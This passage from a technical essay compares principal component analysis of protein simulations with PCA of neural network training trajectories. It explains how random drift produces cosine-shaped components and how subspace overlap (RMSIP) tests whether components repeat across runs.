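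| All 24 runs, Carroll and colleagues | 52,872 | 8,192 | none from lack of snapshots |

Even with all 5,000 of its saved checkpoints, the language model would still have at least 5,001 directions with zero variance.

These zeros come from the number of checkpoints and would appear even if the outputs could move freely in every direction. The analysis cannot distinguish a direction that resists change from one that the available checkpoints did not sample.

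The lysozyme snapshots are far from independent, but this matters least for the small, discarded directions, which are the best-measured part of the protein's motion. If lysozyme settles about as fast as the protein G domain, its 900-picosecond simulation contains roughly 900 independent samples of every component beyond the 50th, but only about 18 of components 9 to 11.

Pooling 24 training runs gives 52,872 observations, which nominally removes the shortage. A small eigenvalue in the pooled data means that no run moved much in that direction and that the runs barely differed along it, which is better evidence than a single run can give. However, neighbouring checkpoints are very similar and all the runs began with the same weights, so far fewer of the observations are independent.

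### A weaker claim

A weaker version of the protein argument could still apply to training. Some directions might settle quickly into steady noise while the network drifts slowly along others. The fast directions would then be near equilibrium at each moment, even though the run as a whole is not.

Liu and colleagues offer the best case for this. They picture the loss of a large language model as a river at the bottom of a steep valley:

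ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

The weight y moves slowly along the river, and x bounces rapidly between the valley walls. If the gradient noise is the same in every direction, the bouncing adds ησ_g²/4 to the loss for each steep direction, however steep it is. The optimiser used for most language models gives a different constant, but the added loss is still proportional to the learning rate.

To test this, they trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small for 10,000 steps and lowered the learning rate over the last 1,000 steps to various final values η_min. Except at the smallest values, the final loss followed a straight line:

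loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min

If the learning rate had stayed at 0.0006, the noise would have added about 0.07 to the loss. The loss was lowest with a final rate of about 0.00005. Liu and colleagues think that with lower final rates, the learning rate fell too quickly for the fast directions to keep up.

The straight line supports the idea of settled noise, but only indirectly, because it comes from the total loss rather than from motion in any particular direction. Liu and colleagues estimate from the line's slope that about 5 million directions are steep, or 4% of the weights. Removing them would leave some 119 million slow directions, compared with the ten or twenty left in lysozyme after its near-constraints are removed.

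Nor could an analyst simply set the fast directions to zero. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025) averages over x in the same type of valley, with noise set by the learning rate, and finds that y moves as if its loss were

c(y) + (η/2) ln a(y)

Lysozyme didn't need this correction because the Gaussians were independent. The correction pushes the network towards wider parts of the valley. If the valley becomes 100 times less steep further along the river, the extra term falls by 2.3η, so the network can drift that way even if c(y) rises slightly. The equation therefore has to include the average force from the fast noise.

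Fast and slow learning could also separate without any noise. If K in the equation for the outputs is constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors shrinks as exp(−κt), where κ is the eigenvalue. An error with κ = 1 is nearly gone by t = 5, while one with κ = 0.001 has barely changed. An analyst could then treat the quickly learned outputs as fixed when studying later training. The toy model that Hoogland and colleagues used to explain forms assumes this kind of separation. Measuring K at several checkpoints would show whether a real network has a gap between large and small eigenvalues, and whether that gap lasts.

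The short protein simulations of 1999 suggest a direct test for settled noise. Researchers could continue training from one late checkpoint many times, with different random batches, and track how far the runs spread apart along each component. The spread should keep growing in a slow direction but level off quickly in a settled one, and a lower learning rate should make it level off at a smaller value.

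A stronger test would be to push the weights a short distance along a supposedly unimportant direction and then resume training. If the weights return quickly and the later large motions are unchanged, that direction can be left out. To test a direction in the outputs this way, researchers would first have to find a change in the weights that moves only the intended combination of outputs.

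## How random drift produces smooth components

A random walk, in which each step is independent of the ones before, has PC scores that change smoothly and bend, although nothing in particular happens at any point along it. The PC scores of a network in training also change smoothly and bend at a few points, so anyone who attributes a bend to an event in training first has to rule out random drift.

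### Steps at right angles

In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A random walk in such a space is therefore much like a path that takes every step at right angles to all the others. The smallest useful example has three snapshots:

| Snapshot | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.71 | −0.24 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.47 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | −0.24 |

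PC1 explains 75% of the variance and PC2 explains 25%. PC1 rises throughout because the first and last snapshots are the furthest apart. PC2 separates the middle snapshot from the other two, so it rises and then falls. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives an arch with the middle snapshot at the top, only because that snapshot comes halfway through the sequence.

Longer walks follow the same pattern. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two snapshots separated by m perpendicular steps of length 1 is m. These distances determine all the PC scores, apart from their signs.

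### Why the scores are cosines

Suppose a walk has T snapshots, and scale it so that each step has length 1. Let X contain the centred snapshots as rows, and let Δ be the table that subtracts each snapshot from the next. The rows of ΔX are then the steps themselves. Since they are perpendicular and have length 1,

ΔXXᵀΔᵀ = I

Multiplying on the left by Δᵀ gives ΔᵀΔXXᵀΔᵀ = Δᵀ. Any list of T numbers u that sums to zero can be written as Δᵀz for some z, so for every such list

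ΔᵀΔ(XXᵀu) = u

The scores on a component sum to zero and form an eigenvector of XXᵀ. If XXᵀu = μu, it follows that μΔᵀΔu = u, or for each snapshot

μ(2u_t − u_{t−1} − u_{t+1}) = u_t

with u₀ = u₁ and u_{T+1} = u_T at the ends. The expression in brackets measures how sharply the score bends at snapshot t, so the bend is proportional to the score itself. Cosines have this property, and the end conditions select the ones that are level at both ends:

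u_t = cos(πk(t − ½)/T), for k = 1, 2, …, T − 1

Substituting this back gives

μ_k = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/T)) ≈ T²/(π²k²)

where the approximation holds when k is much smaller than T. All the μ_k together add up to (T² − 1)/6, so in a long walk the explained variance of component k is

6/(π²k²)

The first four components explain 60.8%, 15.2%, 6.8% and 3.8% of the variance, and the first 12 explain about 95%.

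Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived this formula in a different way, correcting errors in Moore and Ahmed's 2017 analysis of influenza evolution. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the scores and variances closely matched the theory. The steps must spread over many more dimensions than there are steps, but they do not have to be Gaussian or equally large in every direction.

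### Turning points without events

The variance of component k is proportional to 1/k², so the height of its cosine is proportional to 1/k. Writing θ for πt/T, the first two scores are p₁ = A cos θ and p₂ = (A/2) cos 2θ. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1,

p₂ = p₁²/A − A/2

Plotting PC1 against PC2 gives a parabola, and the walk reaches its turning point halfway through the record. Plotting PC1 against PC3 gives an S-shaped curve, with turns one third and two thirds of the way through the record. Curves made by plotting one sinusoid against another are called Lissajous curves.

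The length of the record alone sets the times of these turns. A walk of 50,000 steps turns on PC2 at step 25,000, but if the analyst keeps only the first 20,000 steps, the turn moves to step 10,000. The arch also misleadingly suggests that the walk turns back, because the PC2 score ends where it began. In fact, the squared distance from the start grows at every step.

In 2004 a GROMACS user asked about a "pretty semi-circumference shape" in a plot of the first two components of a protein that hardly seemed to move. Hess (2004) replied in *ED analysis*, a message to the GROMACS mailing list, that the shape did not mean the protein had followed a curved path. Random diffusion makes the first component trace half a cosine period and the second a full period of half the height, and plotting one against the other gives the arc.

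### Drift, momentum and a restoring force

Training differs from a free random walk because the gradient pushes the weights in a consistent direction. If each step includes the same small displacement v, PC1 of a long trajectory points along v. According to Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, the remaining components behave like those of a walk without drift.

Even a very weak drift can dominate the variance. The drift contributes |v|²T²/12 and the random steps contribute about T/6, so the two are equal when |v| = √(2/T). In a record of 1,000 steps, that is a drift of only 4.5% of the length of a random step, which would be hard to notice in any single update.

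Many optimisers also use momentum, which adds a fraction γ of each update to the next. Neighbouring steps then point in similar directions, but the effect fades after roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. A walk much longer than this has the same explained variances as one without momentum, and a shorter walk has even more of its variance in the leading components.

A restoring force changes the result more. Suppose each step first moves the system a fraction α of the way back towards a minimum:

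x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t

where ξ_t is the random step. Early on, the pull is weak and the system moves like a free walk. After about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, the pull balances the random steps at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) from the minimum. With α = 0.01, that happens after about 50 steps, at a distance of about seven step lengths. In a space of very many dimensions the system then wanders around a sphere of this radius and practically never returns to the centre.

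The variance of component k becomes approximately proportional to

1/(α² + (1 − α)π²k²/T²)

If αT is small, the α² term hardly matters and the values are close to those of a random walk, but as αT becomes large, many of the leading components have similar variances. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, for example, the first 20 or so are comparable, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's plots of this case no longer resemble Lissajous curves. Clean cosines therefore indicate that the restoring force has so far had little effect on the system.

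Real systems have both steep and flat directions. The system settles early along the steep ones but keeps spreading along the flat ones, so the flat ones come to dominate the leading components even if they are relatively few.

### Cosine content in protein simulations

Berk Hess found the same pattern in proteins. *Similarities between principal components of protein dynamics and random diffusion* (2000) derives the cosines for a random walk and identifies published and new protein simulations whose leading scores have this shape. Hess argued that these simulations were too short for the shape of the energy surface to influence the protein's motion along the slowest directions. Their leading components described the path that one run happened to take.

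The 1993 lysozyme simulation needed 20 α-carbon components to reach 90% of the variance. A free random walk needs only six, so restoring forces must have spread the variance more evenly in the simulation. But the scores on its first ten components had not settled by the end, so Hess's objection applies most strongly to the components that Amadei and colleagues called essential.

To measure the problem, Hess (2002), in *Convergence of sampling in protein simulations*, introduced the cosine content. For component i with score p_i(t), it is

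(2/T) (∫₀ᵀ cos(iπt/T) p_i(t) dt)² / ∫₀ᵀ p_i(t)² dt

The integral in the numerator measures how well the score matches the expected cosine, and the other factors scale the result to lie between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the score is exactly that cosine. The usual rule, given in GROMACS, is that if the first few components have a cosine content close to 1, the largest fluctuations come from random diffusion and not from the potential energy.

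Other simple motions also have a high cosine content. Applying the formula for PC1 to several shapes gives:

| Score over the record | Cosine content |
|---|---|
| Half cosine | 1 |
| Steady movement in a straight line | 0.99 |
| One sudden jump, halfway through | 0.81 |
| Exponential approach to a final value, five time constants long | 0.69 |
| One sudden jump, a tenth of the way through | 0.22 |
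| Independent noise in every snapshot | close to 0 |

This hardly weakens the warning for a protein at equilibrium, because a protein that moves steadily in one direction, or jumps once and stays there, has not sampled that motion properly either. The last jump in the table gives a low value even though it too happened only once, so a low value does not prove that the sampling is good.

The usual rule that a high cosine content indicates random diffusion fails for a neural network, because training is supposed to move the outputs from one place to another. A network that improved at a perfectly steady rate would have a cosine content of 0.99 without any random motion. A high value therefore shows only that the score changed slowly in one direction, which was already likely.

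Even in proteins, cosine-shaped components do not prove that the motion is random. Palese (2015), in *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis*, designed short simulations of a small copper-carrying protein to have a high cosine content. The correlations between the protein's atoms still differed from those of random motion. The simulations were too short to define the slow components reliably, but they contained real information about the protein.

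Longer simulations reduce the problem but don't always remove it. Schultze (2021) describes the resemblance to cosines as a powerful test of whether a protein simulation has converged, and extends the comparison to a related method that also uses the time order of the snapshots. With that method, some one-microsecond protein simulations, about a thousand times as long as the lysozyme simulations of 1993, still looked strikingly like random walks, especially those of larger proteins.

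### Lissajous curves in trained weights

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their theory with the weights of two image classifiers. One was a linear model trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The other was ResNet-50, trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection. They recorded the weights at every step in short windows at the start, middle and end of training, and less often over the whole run. Because ResNet-50 is too large for a direct PCA, they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions, which roughly preserves the distances between snapshots.

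At the start of training, the linear model moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk. By the middle, its variances had levelled out except for PC1, as they do under a restoring force. ResNet-50 followed the random-walk pattern more closely, and its plots from the middle of training were almost identical to Lissajous curves. The main difference from a random walk was extra variance in PC1, especially near the end. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein interpret this as a random walk with a large drift.

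Over all of training, both models looked more like a random walk whose steps shrink exponentially. To test this, the researchers trained a linear regression model on artificial data, measured how fast its steps shrank, and simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The plots of the two were very similar.

ResNet-50 reached 71% accuracy on images it had not trained on, so it clearly learned during training. A training path can involve a great deal of learning and still look like a random walk in its first few components. In the space of 30,000 directions, the useful part of each update may be small or may keep changing direction, and PCA alone cannot distinguish these cases.

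### False oscillations in smooth data

Random walks are one case of a more general effect. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that PCA can return oscillating components from data that do not oscillate. One cause is smoothness. If snapshots close in time are similar and their similarity depends mainly on the time between them, the components tend to resemble sines and cosines, whatever produced the data.

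The other cause is a difference in timing. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* has a short derivation for brain recordings, in which each neuron responds in the same way but slightly earlier or later than the others. If z(t) is the shared response, a_i its strength in neuron i and τ_i the shift, then

a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

The shifts create a second component that follows z′, the rate of change of the shared response. This component can appear even if the brain has no second signal.

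The same could easily happen in training, because a network may learn one rule at slightly different times on different inputs. Suppose every output follows the same S-shaped learning curve, shifted slightly in time. PC1 then follows the curve, while PC2 rises and falls as the network learns the rule, peaking when learning is fastest. The bend in the plot marks a real event, but PC2 does not represent a second ability that the network gained and lost.

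Ordinary cross-validation, which checks a result on data held back from the analysis, does not detect these false oscillations because smooth held-back data produce them too. Dyer and Kording explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) that PCA optimises one statistical property of the data, and the result need not match the process that generated the data.

### Comparing the variances of two transformers

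The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied has almost the same leading variances as a random walk:

| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% | 78% |

Checkpoint noise could account for most of the gap between the top two rows. If it made up 8% of the variance and were spread thinly over many components, the random-walk values would fall to about 56%, 14% and 6%.

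This likeness does not prove that the outputs moved randomly, because learning that involves no chance can produce it too. Imagine a network whose outputs switch from 0 to 1 one at a time, in a fixed order and at regular intervals, and stay there. Two snapshots m intervals apart differ in m outputs, so their squared distance is m, just as for perpendicular random steps. PCA must therefore return the same cosines and the same explained variances as for a random walk. The three snapshots at the start of this section can be read this way, as a network that learns one output and then another.

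The large share of the language model's variance in three components is not evidence of a hidden low-dimensional structure. A random walk has an even larger share in three components, although each of its steps goes in a new dimension. The variance would be such evidence only if it were more concentrated than in a suitable random comparison, and it is slightly less concentrated.

The regression model fits the random walk less well, because its PC2 is only about half the expected size. A drift in PC1 would not explain this, because if the other components formed a random walk, PC2 would contain 61% of the remaining 35% of the variance, or about 21% of the total. The cause cannot be determined from this mismatch. One large change early in training could raise PC1, and random changes in the 72 untrained numbers per sequence could spread the remaining variance over many small components.

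Explained variances are also a limited test because they do not depend on the order of the checkpoints. The rest of the evidence has to come from the scores and their turning points.

### How far the checks go

Hoogland and colleagues call Lissajous curves the null hypothesis for a training path, the explanation an analyst should assume until there is evidence against it. They don't consider a turning point alone enough to establish an important event.

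Hoogland and colleagues compared their models' first four principal component scores with those of a simulated random walk of 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the models' scores looked sinusoidal only during parts of training. They therefore also warn against dismissing a whole plot as random drift, since one sinusoidal stage can dominate it and hide meaningful behaviour in the other stages.

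The comparison rules out a random walk with steps of constant size throughout training, but not one whose steps shrink, the kind that resembled full training runs in the work on image classifiers. Such a walk moves mostly early on, so the cosines are stretched and squeezed, and only parts of a score may look sinusoidal. The comparison was also made by eye. Calculating the cosine content within each stage would make it more precise, though steady learning could still give a high value.

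Requiring a turn to appear in all three pairs of components is stricter, but the three plots are not independent, because they share the same three scores. An ideal random walk turns at its midpoint in the plane of PC1 and PC2, and it turns at the same moment, around the same point, in the plane of PC2 and PC3. The rule rejects this random walk only because there is no turn there in the plane of PC1 and PC3. Since two of the three plots show the same turn even though no event occurred, modest noise or smoothing could be enough for a false match.

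The flat minimum in the distance from a form is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost every step on a smooth three-dimensional path has some point that satisfies the definition of a form. The definition sets three derivatives to zero, which gives three linear equations for the form's three coordinates.

Random walks also have points from which their distance stays near its minimum for a long time, even when distance is measured in the whole output space. The ideal walk's squared distance from one point on the PC2 axis stays within 1% of its minimum for about 29% of the record. The ranges that Hoogland and colleagues give for their two language forms cover 7% and 15% of training, although they may not have used the same 1% limit. A long, flat minimum is thus compatible with random drift. The content of the language forms is better evidence for them, particularly the induction patterns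 in the later one, because a random walk would not favour those positions in a text.

Carroll and colleagues relied more on information from outside the PCA, namely the loss on new tasks and the exact predictions of the two regression methods.

Comparing the networks with the ridge regression predictions answers the random-walk objection much better. A random walk in 8,192 dimensions has almost no chance of approaching a point chosen in advance, and its squared distance from that point normally keeps growing. Random drift therefore cannot explain why the intermediate networks came close to ridge regression in the full output space.

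The timing of the bends also counts against a shared artefact. Among the networks that passed near ridge regression, the bends came later when there were more tasks to memorise. If all 24 runs had followed the same cosine, they would have turned at the same checkpoint.

Pooling the runs changes the components that a random walk would produce. *Fortuitous Correlations in Molecular Dynamics Simulations* recommends pooling several protein simulations because chance correlations in a single run can distort its leading components. For 24 independent random walks from one starting point, there are 23 independent ways the runs can differ, and the leading variance is shared equally among them. No component can explain more than 1/23 of the total variance, or 4.3%, so the first two can explain at most 8.7%. The scores on the leading components would also move away from the start without turning back.

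The first two joint components of the transformers explain 27.5% of the variance, so the runs did not drift independently. Part of the reason is that every network learned the same task from the same initial weights. This shared movement could restore a common arch, so the high percentage alone does not validate the bends.

Interpreting PC1 requires the same caution. PC1 follows the loss on the familiar task, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a random walk also has a PC1 that changes steadily in one direction. Two quantities that change steadily will correlate whatever their causes, so PC1's match with the loss is much less informative than PC2's match with the two regression methods.

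Known methods like these are rarely available for language models, where nobody can write down the intermediate solutions in advance. An analyst can still build a random comparison from the training run by taking the change in outputs between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, reversing the sign of a random half of the changes, and adding them up to form a new path. This path keeps the original step sizes and checkpoint spacing but loses any consistent direction. If it has the same variances and bends as the original, those features are not evidence of directed learning.

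An even simpler test is to shorten the record, for example by dropping the last 20,000 steps of a 50,000-step run, and repeat the PCA. A turn that moves from step 25,000 to step 15,000 reflects the length of the record, while one that stays in place is more likely to reflect an event in training.

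## Whether the components repeat

Two independent random walks in many dimensions have the same cosine-shaped scores, but their leading components are almost perpendicular. Comparing the components from repeated simulations or training runs is therefore more informative than measuring the cosine content of one run. Protein researchers began making such comparisons in the mid-1990s but soon disagreed about the results, partly because some compared single components and others whole subspaces.

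### Measuring subspace overlap

Suppose two analyses use the same coordinates and each keeps M components, a₁ to a_M and b₁ to b_M. The usual measure of their overlap is the root mean square inner product, or RMSIP:

RMSIP = √[(1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²]

For each aᵢ, the sum over j is the share of aᵢ's squared length that lies in the other subspace. The formula averages these shares and takes the square root. It gives 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Papers from the 1990s often leave out the square root, and an overlap of 0.5 reported that way is an RMSIP of 0.71.

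Take two-dimensional subspaces in three dimensions. The first analysis returns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which span the horizontal plane. The second returns (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. All four squared inner products are ½, so

RMSIP = √(2/2) = 1

Neither component of the second analysis matches one from the first, but both pairs span the same plane. This is common when two components have nearly equal variances, because a small sampling error can then rotate them within their plane.

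Suppose a third analysis returns (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, √3/2), which span a plane tilted by 60°. The squared inner products with the first pair are 1, 0, 0 and ¼, so RMSIP = √(1.25/2) = 0.79.

That value is slightly below the value expected by chance. On average, a given M-dimensional subspace contains M/D of the squared length of a random direction in D dimensions, so two random M-dimensional subspaces have an RMSIP of about √(M/D). This is 0.82 for planes in three dimensions, but only 0.24 for ten components and the 168 α-carbon coordinates of a protein with 56 amino acids.

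Lange and Grubmüller (2006), in *Can Principal Components Yield a Dimension Reduced Description of Protein Dynamics*, criticise RMSIP for giving every direction equal weight. If the tilted plane's data have variance 10 along the axis it shares with the horizontal plane and 1 along the tilted axis, the horizontal plane captures 93% of the variance. If the variances are swapped, it captures only 32%, although RMSIP is 0.79 in both cases.

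### The dispute over short simulations

de Groot, van Aalten and colleagues (1996), in *The Consistency of Large Concerted Motions in Proteins in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, simulated the B1 domain of protein G 13 times. Seven reference runs differed only in the initial velocities of the atoms. Six of these lasted 300 picoseconds and the seventh lasted 1 nanosecond. Four more runs each changed one setting, such as the temperature, and two had no water. The table compares the first ten components of each kind of run with those of the reference runs, after taking the square root of the published averages.

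| Simulation | RMSIP with reference runs |
|---|---|
| Other 300-picosecond reference runs | 0.70 |
| 1-nanosecond reference run | 0.73 |
| Four runs with one changed setting | 0.69–0.72 |
| Vacuum, reduced charges | 0.69 |
| Vacuum, full charges | 0.61 |
| Random subspaces | 0.24 |

Changing a setting made no more difference than changing the velocities, so de Groot and colleagues attributed the imperfect overlap mainly to limited sampling. Individual components differed between runs, but the subspace was roughly reproducible.

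RMSIP did not distinguish the vacuum run with reduced charges from the runs in water, but a second measure gave 1.52 for that vacuum run and only 1.05 to 1.20 for the runs in water. This second measure penalises a match between a high-variance component in one run and a low-variance component in another.

de Groot and colleagues also argued that comparing two short runs underestimates how good each one is, because both contain noise. If the errors are independent, the overlap before the square root is roughly the square of each run's overlap with the true subspace. A value of 0.49 between runs would then mean about 0.70 with the true subspace, or an RMSIP of 0.84. But the errors may not be independent. All the runs began from the same crystal structure, and if none had time to reach some distant state, they would agree with one another and still miss the same motion.

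Two other groups had drawn more pessimistic conclusions. Clarage and colleagues (1995) compared the halves of a short simulation of myoglobin, an oxygen-storing protein. De Groot and colleagues report that Clarage's group concluded a few hundred picoseconds was too short for the dynamics to equilibrate. Balsera and colleagues (1996) simulated G-actin, a protein with 375 amino acids, for 470 picoseconds. According to Hayward, they analysed the two halves separately and found no stable leading subspace.

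Amadei, Ceruso and Di Nola (1999) defended short simulations, arguing that a few hundred picoseconds are generally enough to define the essential subspace. Hayward cites 2-nanosecond simulations of protein L and cytochrome c551 from this period as evidence of stable subspaces.

Results for five proteins lie between the two positions. de Groot, van Aalten and colleagues (1997), in *Prediction of Protein Conformational Freedom From Distance Constraints*, compared the first ten components from the two halves of each simulation:

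| Protein | Amino acids | Length | RMSIP between halves | RMSIP by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 domain of protein G | 56 | 1 nanosecond | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| SH3 domain | 57 | 1 nanosecond | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| HPr | 85 | 300 picoseconds | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Calmodulin | 143 | 500 picoseconds | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| T4 lysozyme | 164 | 1 nanosecond | 0.70 | 0.14 |

For every protein, the leading components from the two halves of a run overlap far more than they would by chance. However, about 50% of the squared length of the leading components from one half lies outside the subspace spanned by those from the other.

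The same study also compared the simulations with random structures generated by a program called CONCOORD, which kept the distances between atoms within set limits without calculating any forces or motion. The leading subspace of these structures matched that of the simulations with an RMSIP of 0.64 to 0.73, about as well as the halves of a simulation matched each other. The bonds and contacts of the folded protein therefore seem to determine much of the subspace. They are the same in every run, which may help explain why the subspace repeats.

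CONCOORD structures are also independent of one another, unlike successive simulation snapshots. The RMSIP between two sets of only 250 structures was 0.90 to 0.95. Whether the components repeat depends more on the number of independent samples than on the number of snapshots.

### Longer simulations

Lange and Grubmüller re-examined the question using a 450-nanosecond simulation of crambin and a 200-nanosecond simulation of T4 lysozyme, an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. They calculated components separately for short fragments from different times in each simulation. For every structure in the full simulation, they then measured what share of its squared displacement from the mean lay in the fragment's subspace, and averaged these shares. Unlike RMSIP, this measure gives more weight to directions with large motion.

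In crambin, 14 components from a 1-nanosecond fragment captured 67% of the displacement in the full simulation, which was 86% of the most that any 14 components could capture. A random subspace of that size would capture about 10%. In T4 lysozyme, 30 of the 492 components from a 5-nanosecond fragment captured about 84%.

Lange and Grubmüller simulated a random walk with 200,000 steps in 200 dimensions and found low similarity unless a fragment contained more than half of the walk. For the proteins, a fragment as short as 1% of the simulation contained the dominant directions.

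Both long simulations visited at least three major conformational regions, but most fragments shorter than 50 nanoseconds included only one. Motion within one region evidently contains information about the routes to others.

These results largely settle the dispute. Lange and Grubmüller compared single components from 500-picosecond fragments and found mismatches similar to those in G-actin. Single components remained unreliable over longer times. Balsera and colleagues were right about the components, but a sufficiently large subspace is much more stable.

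How much of the motion a subspace captures depends on its size, however, and nine components from 5 nanoseconds of crambin captured only about 54% of the displacement. The subspaces also described structures far from the mean less accurately. Even 450 nanoseconds is short compared with the microseconds to milliseconds that many biological processes take, so a subspace that is stable over hundreds of nanoseconds could still miss a slower motion in another direction.

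Researchers seldom have a long simulation to use as a reference, so Lange and Grubmüller tested a substitute. They calculated components from one fragment and measured how well those components described the next fragment of equal length. After a small linear correction, this measure predicted the similarity to the full simulation with a typical error of 0.04.

More recent protein studies include repeats in the analysis. *Elucidating the structural dynamics induced by active site mutations in 3C protease* (2025) pools three replicate simulations of each form of a viral enzyme and uses the RMSIP of the first ten components to compare the normal enzyme with its mutants. *Effects of Selective Substitution of Cysteine Residues on the Conformational Properties* (2019) adds a baseline by dividing the RMSIP between two peptides by a value based on the overlap between the halves of each peptide's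 simulation. A low ratio indicates a difference that sampling error alone cannot explain.

### Comparison with crystal structures

Repeated simulations can agree and still be wrong, because they all use the same approximate force field. Experimental structures provide an independent check. T4 lysozyme is well suited to this because crystallographers have solved its structure in many crystal forms, which differ in how far the protein's two domains are open.

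de Groot, Hayward and colleagues (1998), in *Domain Motions in Bacteriophage T4 Lysozyme*, applied PCA to 38 of these structures and to three 1-nanosecond simulations. They measured how much of the squared length of each of the first two crystal components lay in the space of the first five components from a simulation. The shares ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, with an average of 0.78. The same comparison between pairs of simulations gave 0.34 to 0.85, with an average of 0.59.

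The simulations thus resembled the crystals more than they resembled each other. The noise argument from 1996 predicts this pattern. If the crystal structures define the main motions fairly precisely, comparing a simulation with them involves one large error instead of the two involved in comparing simulations with each other.

Individual components again matched less well than the subspace. The first crystal component is mainly a hinge motion that closes the two domains, and the second is mainly a twist. In the pooled simulations the order is reversed. An analyst who compared only PC1 with PC1 would have missed much of the agreement.

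The first component also contained 86% of the variance in the crystals but only 29% in the pooled simulations. The small number of crystal structures does not explain this difference, because 38 evenly spaced snapshots from the simulations still gave only 32%. Crystal packing may suppress the twist, or the force field may exaggerate it. A collection of crystals is also not a random sample of the protein's states, so its variances partly reflect which crystal forms researchers happened to obtain.

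The check is not fully independent, because the simulations started from structures in the same collection. But a single starting structure does not specify a direction of motion, so this cannot easily explain the agreement. Lange and Grubmüller later used the 38 structures as a reference for fragments of their 200-nanosecond simulation. The similarity rose with fragment length at about the same rate as when the simulation itself was the reference.

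### What counts as a repeat in training

A longer protein simulation revisits the same states and so gives a better estimate of one fixed covariance matrix, whereas a longer training run adds new behaviour. So if the components change when training continues, the original ones may still have been accurate for the shorter period.

A training procedure with random initial weights and a random order of examples defines a population of possible runs. The average covariance matrix of that population is a stable quantity to estimate, because it does not depend on any one random seed. Training again with a new seed therefore corresponds to simulating a protein again with new velocities. Runs that share initial weights but receive different data are a weaker test, because they cannot show how much the starting point matters.

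The noise argument also applies to training runs if they all follow roughly the same pattern with random deviations, but not if they fall into distinct groups. If half the networks learn one rule first and the other half start with a different rule, the average covariance matrix combines the two routes into one that no network takes. An analyst should therefore check the overlap for every pair of seeds as well as the average.

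The chance value √(M/D) is also too low a baseline for training. Successful networks begin with similar outputs and end near the same correct answers, so their runs are likely to share at least one direction. If two runs share exactly one of M components and the rest are perpendicular, RMSIP is √(1/M). With two components this is 0.71, whereas random planes in 8,192 dimensions give 0.016. An RMSIP of 0.71 could therefore mean just that both networks learned the task. The analyst can remove the direction from the average initial output to the correct answers before running PCA, then check whether the remaining components still overlap.

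A joint analysis of several seeds also requires choosing which mean to subtract. De Groot and colleagues subtracted each simulation's own mean before pooling the T4 lysozyme runs, so that differences between the runs' average structures would not affect the components. Doing the same for training runs would leave only the average motion within runs. Subtracting one overall mean, as in the joint analysis of transformers, also lets lasting differences between networks appear as components.

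Neural network training has no close counterpart to crystal structures. A protein simulation can misrepresent the real molecule, but a training run is itself the process under study. The analyst needs to know whether the components recur in other networks, and no separate experiment on the same network can show that. Predictions from a known method, such as ridge regression, are a useful comparison but not an independent record of the network's motion.

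### Two halves of one training run

Hayward describes a stability test for a protein in thermal equilibrium that compares two parts of a simulation. At equilibrium, both parts sample the same distribution, so any difference is sampling error. The two halves of a training run come from different stages of learning, so the same calculation measures how consistent the direction of change was.

Suppose two outputs follow the same path in every seed, moving from (0, 0) up to (0, 1) in the first half of training and then across to (1, 1) in the second. PC1 is vertical in the first half and horizontal in the second, so the overlap between halves is 0, even though the overlap between seeds is 1.

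Components can also repeat within a run but differ between runs. If each network drifts steadily in a straight line, in a direction determined by its initial weights, the two halves of any run have the same PC1, but runs from two different seeds may have perpendicular PC1s.

A high overlap between the first and second halves of a run is evidence of a persistent direction, because the two halves of a random walk consist of different independent steps and their overlap should be close to chance. It is not evidence that another run would repeat that direction. Comparing odd-numbered with even-numbered checkpoints is no better as a test of repetition, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical and the two sets would agree almost perfectly even for a random walk.

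### Independent sets of inputs

A component that describes a general change in behaviour should also appear when the analyst tests the network on new inputs. Comparing components across input sets is harder than comparing them across seeds, because each input set has its own output coordinates. The inner product between components from different sets has no meaning, even if the two vectors have the same number of entries.

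The two analyses share the checkpoints, so an analyst can put the time courses, scaled to length 1, into the RMSIP formula in place of the components.

But random drift can also produce a high overlap here. Two unrelated random walks have nearly the same cosine-shaped time courses, so their overlap in time is close to 1 even though their directions are unrelated. A high value is informative only if the time courses clearly depart from the cosines. A bend at the same unusual step on both input sets would be stronger evidence than two similar smooth curves.

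The same problem affects comparisons between seeds. If the networks receive the same inputs, the analyst can compare the directions themselves with RMSIP, which is a better test than comparing plots of their scores.

### Published comparisons of training runs

Carroll and colleagues varied the architecture but not the random seed. Their main networks had four attention heads per layer and an internal width of 512. The three smaller designs had widths of 128 or 256, and one of them had a single head per layer.

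The evidence that the components repeat across these designs comes from plots of the scores, and different directions could in principle produce similar curves. A second result, which does not depend on PCA, is that in every architecture, among the networks that passed near ridge regression, those with more tasks to memorise reached their lowest loss on new tasks at a later step. This is stronger evidence that the learning sequence repeats than that the components do.

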